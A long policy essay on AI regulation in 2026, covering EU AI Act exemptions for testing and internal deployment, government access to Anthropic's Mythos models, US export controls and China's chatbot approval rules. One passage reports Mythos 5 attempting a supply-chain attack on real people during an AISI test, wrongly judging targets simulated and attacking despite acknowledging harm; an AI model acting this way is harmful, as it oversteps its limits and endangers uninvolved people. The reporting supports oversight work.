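Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Unlike the exclusion for testing, this exemption still applies once the model is in use. A company could try to claim it by describing its internal models as research tools.

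Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads this exemption narrowly, for good reasons. The words "specifically" and "sole" exclude models with several purposes, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production.

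Under this approach, whether AI work counts as scientific research would depend on its scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would probably qualify, as would a model built only to study how neural networks work internally. Work to improve the training of the next commercial model would not qualify as scientific research.

Scale is a weaker criterion for scientific research than purpose. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and obviously scientific, and the GDPR's description of research does not mention size. Purpose can also be hard to determine, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later. But OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet either criterion. They test their leading models mainly to sell them or improve later products, so the research exemption is a poor defence for most of their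 work.

### When the tested model is already on sale

The exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) is much stronger, but it ends when the model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was offering the same model in Europe at the time, it could hardly claim that the test took place before the model was placed on the market.

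The answer may depend on what counts as the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run. Later work by the provider, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle and does not create a new model. Suppose a company sells one version of a model and gives another copy months of extra training in programming. On the Commission's view, a test of the second copy concerns a model already on the market. A company that tests a model from a fresh pre-training run has a much better claim to the exclusion, even if it sells an older model under almost the same name.

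The guidelines do not bind the courts, but this part makes sense, because without it a provider could avoid its duties by making a small change to a model and declaring that it had gone back to the testing phase. The Commission would still have to show that the versions in the July tests shared a pre-training run with models on the European market. The companies know whether they did and outsiders generally do not, so this is an obvious subject for a request for information.

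Once a model is on the market, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and reduce risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. This wording probably gives the Commission its best argument, because it is in a binding article and expressly mentions development. The Commission can argue, without claiming to supervise every test, that a company selling a powerful model in Europe must consider what the model might do during further testing and protect against it. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources, who seem to have a similar argument in mind, said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

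A defender of the exclusion could argue that Article 55 covers only risks that remain in the finished product, such as a dangerous tendency that arose in training, and not accidents during development. The text allows this reading, but it fits poorly with the duty to protect the model and its hardware, since an insecure test environment can endanger outsiders as much as an insecure product can.

### The notification duty and the Code as evidence

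The duty to notify shows that the legislators did not mean to leave companies entirely alone until release. If Article 2(8) ruled out every obligation before a model reached the market, companies would often not have to report a model that will exceed 10^25 operations until the report was of little use. But the duty only requires companies to tell the Commission that a model exists or is coming, so it does not establish that they must already meet the safety duties in Article 55. A company with no plans to offer the model in Europe could also argue that it need not notify the Commission at all.

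The Code of Practice goes further by committing its signatories to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. They would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that their tests are not its concern after promising to manage the risks of those tests.

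However, the Code is a weaker legal argument than it appears, because companies signed it voluntarily and a code cannot extend the Act to activities that the legislators excluded. The AI Office can use a broken promise as evidence that a company does not meet Article 55, and Article 101 tells the Commission to consider commitments made in codes when it sets a fine. But the Commission still needs a violation of the Act itself to impose one. The Code is least useful against companies that never signed it, such as Meta, because they could contest the Commission's reading of the Act without contradicting themselves.

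### Models that companies keep for their own use

A company may stop testing a model and start using it internally without ever releasing it, which Pistillo calls internal deployment. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies' uses for such models include writing code and helping to develop the models' successors.

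Pistillo argues that the Act can apply at this point. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, even without an outside customer. An American developer could therefore come under the Act by giving staff in its Dublin office access to an internal programming agent. The rules for models refer only to placing on the market, but according to Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

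The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so it does not help the leading developers much.

This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, it relies heavily on a recital, so it is open to the same objection as the claim that European copyright opt-outs apply to training in Virginia. Second, the definition of "putting into service" refers to use in the Union. If a company restricts an unreleased model to employees in San Francisco, only the rule on output could still apply. Pistillo suggests that it could if the company sent the model's research results to staff in the EU who used them there. A cautious company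 could avoid doing this, though with some inconvenience.

Pistillo concludes that it is still unsettled whether the Act applies to internal deployment. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU's legislators could have written a similar rule but did not, which makes it harder to argue that the Act covers internal deployment. If it doesn't, however, a developer could keep its most dangerous models out of the AI Office's reach by not selling them in Europe, which would be a perverse result for a law about systemic risk.

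### What the Commission can probably do

The Commission has a strong legal basis for its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in Europe, and the Commission may request any information it needs to assess whether those models comply. How a company contains its models during tests is relevant to its security and risk assessment for the models it sells. Both companies have replied, so neither has challenged this power by refusing to answer.

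A fine would be more difficult. The Commission has a good argument under Article 55 if the models in the tests were already on the market, or shared a pre-training run with ones that were, but Article 2(8) gives the companies a strong defence if they were new models that nobody outside the company could use. The companies could also object that a fine was retroactive, because the Article 55 duties were in force in July 2026 but the power to fine did not begin until August. The Commission would avoid this objection if it found that the companies had left the same security problems unfixed after 2 August.

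The Commission may never need to settle these points. Under Article 93, the companies could offer commitments on how they isolate models during tests, or on outside evaluation, and the Commission could make those commitments binding. This would probably change testing sooner than several years of litigation over the meaning of "market". But other developers would learn less from it, because the Commission would close the case without a court deciding how far the Act extends.

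### Staff and pressure for full enforcement

The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its unit for evaluating models reportedly had 36 staff in July 2026. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Outside experts can help with evaluations, but few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and the developers employ many of them.

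The office has tried to get more information from other sources. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower tool may be especially useful for learning about internal testing, because employees are often the only people outside management who know what happened.

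The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a company cannot change its regulator by opening an office in another member state. This is an advantage over the GDPR, under which Italy lost its case against OpenAI because authority had passed to Ireland. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

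In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations called on EU leaders to support full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they ask the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also say the most demanding duties depend too much on what companies report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

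The concern about verification is well founded because the AI Office cannot directly observe tests that a company runs on servers in California. It can compare the company's answers with its earlier documents and punish any lie it discovers. An evaluation under Article 92 would show how a model behaves when officials test it, but not necessarily how securely the company ran its own tests months earlier. To assess that, the Commission would need internal records, which it can request, and someone with the time and expertise to read them.

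## Access for government testers: Claude Mythos in Britain and the EU

Government experts can learn more about a model by testing it than by reading its developer's answers, but first they need access to it. Access is hardest to get when the developer does not offer the model to the public. In 2026 Anthropic allowed only organisations it had chosen to use Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of the first version the same month, although it has no legal power to demand a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September to test a later version. In between, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its newest models for everyone.

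### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The company's page on the programme, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it has no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

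The restriction had a sensible purpose, since defenders need time to fix their software before attackers get a similar tool. But it also let a private company decide which countries' defenders got a head start. By July the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

In June Anthropic released two successors. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use for hacking, and Mythos 5 only to approved partners. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

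### What Britain's AI Security Institute tested

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in 2023, and the institute has run the same kinds of hacking test on AI models ever since. This let it compare Mythos directly with earlier models, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. An independent comparison was useful because Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable.

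The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a target and find a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring this network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10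 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

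AISI also examined Anthropic's safeguards and how the models behave. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI was one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards before the launch of Fable 5.

During an AISI test in July, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with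 other companies' models. Government testers evidently need secure test environments just as much as developers do.

### How the EU obtained Mythos 5

The European Commission spent the spring seeking access to Mythos. Its AI Office had talked to Anthropic but still had no access by early May, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic also declined to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

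George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, offered it access to a new OpenAI model that could also find and exploit weaknesses in software. The offer helped the Commission prepare for such models in general, but European officials could not use it to learn what Mythos itself would do. It also put some pressure on Anthropic, which now looked less cooperative than its main competitor.

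A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers might not have been enough, because they apply to models on the EU market and Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. However, a model can be placed on the market under the AI Act without a public launch. If Anthropic supplied Mythos to even one partner in the EU as part of its business, the Commission could probably treat the model as being on the market.

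Evaluating Fable may be another way for the EU to test Mythos. Anthropic releases Fable and Mythos in pairs, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Mythos as the version with relaxed safeguards. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two share a pre-training run. If they do, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as the same model, and an evaluation of Fable under Article 92 of the AI Act could arguably extend to Mythos.

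The Commission has not had to test either argument. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Regnier credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new powers, which had begun five weeks earlier, may have encouraged the company to agree, but the Commission does not appear to have used them to obtain access.

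The EU's success was also incomplete. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that access came three months after the first partners received Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and does not enforce the AI Act, so its tests do not replace an evaluation by the AI Office.

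### American export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

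The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends these letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

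Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally doubtful. Anthropic's customers had only remote access to the models, and Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce soon withdrew it, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

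A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and the models returned on 1 July. IT Pro reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access. By blocking a product that was already on sale, American officials within three weeks got much of what the Commission was still asking for.

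Foreign governments had no say in these decisions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the US ban also covered cyber defenders from America's international partners. A company that must choose between an American order and a European request will follow the order, and a European threat to remove its model from the market has little force when Washington has already removed it.

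### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Britain's arrangement ran into trouble in September, after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

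On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relies on a Politico report, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

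The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that developers could again give AISI early access (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Butcher also blames the White House for the refusal of Mythos 5.1. This is plausible but unproven. The request that Politico described concerned models released three weeks later, and OpenAI let AISI test Astra at about the same time as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House's request was not a legal order, but Anthropic had good reason to take such a request seriously after losing its newest models for more than two weeks in June.

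### British law and the missing frontier AI bill

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no general right to test a model and cannot fine a company that refuses. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 dispute that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing.

The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the promise in weaker terms. Ministers later said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments on testing legally binding, but they kept postponing the bill.

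Britain still had no such law when Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. He had just received a letter from AISI warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, including independent checks on developers. He told the committee that the experts doing the checks might work inside the AI companies, according to a transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

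For now, companies can still refuse to give AISI access to their models. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers developers AISI's help with independent evaluation but does not mention a frontier AI bill. It promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to improve their security and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help Britain withstand attacks that use models like Mythos, but it would not give AISI access to those models.

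Ministers could try to use existing powers instead. The strongest probably comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them review purchases of companies, shares and some assets on national security grounds. They can block a purchase or attach conditions, even if the company is foreign, as long as it has activities or customers in Britain. If an investor wanted a large stake in an AI developer, ministers could conceivably make testing by AISI a condition of approval. But training or releasing a new model does not trigger this power, and any condition must address a risk that comes from the purchase.

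Other British powers serve narrower purposes. The Information Commissioner can inspect how a company handles personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can require the largest technology companies to carry out tests for competition cases. The Online Safety Act deals with harmful content. None of these powers was designed for testing whether an unreleased model can attack a power station.

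The government may have more influence as a customer. Butcher reports that it plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks, and it could ask for early access to new models as part of a contract. A developer could still refuse and lose the contract.

### Withheld products and trade threats

The June order alarmed European politicians. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the Commission's reaction two days later. On 14 July a committee of the European Parliament questioned Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, about Europe's reliance on AI that the United States can switch off. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Dutch member Dirk Gotink said the transatlantic partnership was perhaps less solid than Europeans had expected.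 Kim van Sparrentak, another Dutch member, asked how Anthropic would stop others from using the model "for geopolitical gain". When Greenberg came instead of Anthropic's head of public policy, whom the committee had invited, van Sparrentak took it as a sign that the company did not care about Europe.

Companies sometimes choose to keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there until 2025 because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The companies lose some business this way, but they also put pressure on legislators, whose voters and local businesses have to do without the products.

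The American government has added trade threats. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries with such rules. In December the US Trade Representative listed European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral. The Commission still fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act that month, so the threats did not stop enforcement altogether. But they could discourage officials from starting new cases, which would be much harder to observe.

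### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

Voluntary access has been faster so far. AISI published its first results on Mythos in the same month Anthropic announced the model, while the EU took months to get a version for ENISA. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Commission could not compel companies to give access until August. But an evaluation under Article 92 would probably take longer even with a willing company, because it usually follows a request for information.

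Compulsory access can be deeper in principle, since the Commission can ask for source code. But testers also benefit from the developer's help, for example in setting up the model or testing a version without its usual filters, and a company that cooperates only because it has to may do no more than the law requires. AISI's work on safeguards, successive versions and model reasoning suggests that voluntary access can also be quite deep, though the company decides how much access to give.

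AISI has also published a good deal, including results that reflect badly on Anthropic's model. An institute that needs the company's permission for its next test might be tempted to soften its findings. There is no clear sign that AISI did this with Mythos, as the critical report on Mythos 5 appeared in October, soon after the dispute over access. But outsiders cannot know what the institute left out. Forcing companies to give access would not guarantee publication either, because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains.

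The two arrangements differ most when a company refuses access. Britain could only complain and lobby, while the European Commission can fine the company if the AI Act covers the model. Compulsory access is therefore more reliable when a company is unwilling, but neither arrangement offers much protection if the American government forbids access.

For this reason, a paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guaranteed access with other governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. Britain has something to offer in return. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so American officials could benefit from its tests too. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic. He argues that the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a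 security asset, and he considers any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The reversal in October is some evidence against this view, but a guarantee would be worth more than the White House's current policy, which changed twice in 2026.

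## Approval before release: China's rules for generative AI

In China, a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that also oversees internet censorship, before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, can test a model only if the developer agrees.

### The 2023 Interim Measures and their exemptions

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully, uphold "socialist core values" and keep their services from producing prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

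Article 2, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without the CAC's approval. Because the exemption depends on who the users are, it covers even very dangerous models.

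The approval process applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a vague category that in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China begins with a safety assessment, which it can do itself or give to an outside firm. Under TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, the company records whether it meets each requirement, with evidence. If it falls short, it must explain why and either show that another measure works equally well or describe how it will fix the problem. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre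 at Georgetown University.

The company must also file its algorithm with the CAC, a separate duty that comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview for businesses, explains that the synthetic media rules extend this duty to companies that only supply the technology.

Next, the company applies to the CAC's local office to file the chatbot itself, and submits its assessment report, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials try out the chatbot before the national CAC decides. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one developer had failed the first time without learning exactly why, and had needed months of guessing and adjusting to pass. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that individual guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to gmt8press' *The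 average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The Chinese term for this step, *bei'an*, means filing for the record. In practice the step works more like a licence, because the company should not launch the chatbot until it has a filing number.

A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model registers the app with the local office instead of repeating the whole process. Either way, the app must display its model's name and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page.

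By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Many products have completed the process, but the CAC does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up.

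### The tests in the national standard

The company's assessment now follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

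CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, gives these figures:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of any size | No more than 5% unlawful or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
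| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

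A company cannot use any content from a source that exceeds the 5% limit, even if most of that content is harmless. It can use a source under the limit but must still filter out the unlawful material.

The figures are almost the same as in TC260-003, but only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% rate for answers remain in the main text. The 2025 standard moves the others to an appendix of reference methods. It is slightly stricter in one respect, since a company used to need only 4,000 items from its training data as a whole.

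The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. It has to train the model to give answers that officials will accept.

The Beijing company might find 90 unlawful posts in a sample of 2,000 from a forum it wants to use (4.5%), so it may collect the forum's posts. Its finished chatbot might then give acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 risky questions (93%) and refuse 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But if it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), it fails. Suppose the company retrains the chatbot to be less cautious, and it now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer (4%) but also only 282 of those it should refuse (94%). It fails again, and the company has to keep adjusting it until it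 meets both limits.

A sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly reliable result. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would reach 90% only about 3% of the time. A bigger weakness than sampling error is that the company writes the test questions and can use them to improve the model, so a model may score well partly because it has learned the test.

### Rules on the sources of training data

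The standard also requires companies to keep records of the data they collect and bars them from taking pages that a website has closed to crawlers through robots.txt. The robots.txt rule resembles the EU's opt-out, but in China it is part of an assessment before release. Companies that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard does not define a ratio. TC260-003 also prohibited training on information that Chinese law requires to be blocked.

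Companies need people's consent to train on their personal information, unless another legal ground applies. This rule is formally stricter than the European approach, under which developers usually rely on legitimate interest. But China's privacy law allows reasonable use of information that is already public, so the difference may be small for data from the web. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

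### Supervision and penalties after release

After the launch, the company must employ people to monitor the chatbot, accept complaints, suspend users who repeatedly enter unlawful content, and assess the chatbot again after important updates. The appendix recommends updating the list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week and the test questions every month. This lets the company add political topics as they become sensitive.

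The Interim Measures mostly leave penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. If none of these applies, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns against many products at once. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million unlawful items, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal, and the totals do not show how many of the products came from companies that train their own models.

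### The effect on models' answers

Chinese models answer political questions differently from American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gap persisted when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that it does not come only from training on censored Chinese websites.

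In September 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference. CAISI has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

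Neither study compared the same model before and after the approval process, so they cannot isolate its effect. Chinese companies would censor their chatbots to some extent even without the process, because other laws already make them responsible for prohibited content. Still, the standard requires companies to filter training data and to make safe answers a main goal of training, so the process has probably changed the models themselves and not only the filters around them.

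### Labels and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a visible or audible label, such as a line of text on a picture, if the content could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these hidden labels and tell users when content is, or probably is, AI-generated. In February 2026 the authorities took action against false information spread without AI labels, as 植德律师事务所 reported that month.

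The labelling rules affect a product's output and do not require a company to change how it trains its model. The same is largely true of the rules on AI companions that five government bodies issued in April 2026. The companion rules bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties and require safety measures from launch to shutdown, according to gmt8press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026).

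An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These provisions create no specific duties for developers. The law's higher fines probably matter more to them. A company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to secure its network or remove prohibited content. That is far below the EU's maximum fines, but a Chinese company is likely to fear losing permission to operate much more than a fine.

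### Severe risks and the planned AI law

Chinese officials have more direct control over training data and release than the authorities in the other cases. They can stop a launch because of the training data, and the company has to show that it meets the requirements before it earns anything from the product. But they use this control mainly to regulate content. None of the 31 risk types is specifically about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, breaks into computers or escapes human control.

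TC260-003 did mention such dangers. It told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it contained no test for any of these dangers, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the passage. The government has since put similar warnings in a separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons.

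The existing tests would also be poorly suited to severe risks, because they average over many kinds of question. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern terrorism, the minimum the appendix allows. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, so a model that failed them all would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The separate refusal test could also miss the problem. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern terrorism, again the minimum, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered all 12 could still pass with a refusal rate of 96%. Officials would probably notice such a model when trying it themselves, but the standard would not require them to reject it. A bank of questions also cannot measure whether an agent can take over a company network, which Britain's AI Security Institute tests with simulated networks.

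The planned AI law could fill this gap. The government first put such a law on its agenda in 2023, and on 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed it up (钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). On 3 November, agency official Wang Ruomeng announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng, with transition periods for companies and with regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under supervision. Developers and operators should also disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

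Wang also called the AI safety incidents of 2026 a global problem that no single company or country could solve. 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026) reports that Wang wanted countries to cooperate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to incidents. China and the United States had agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

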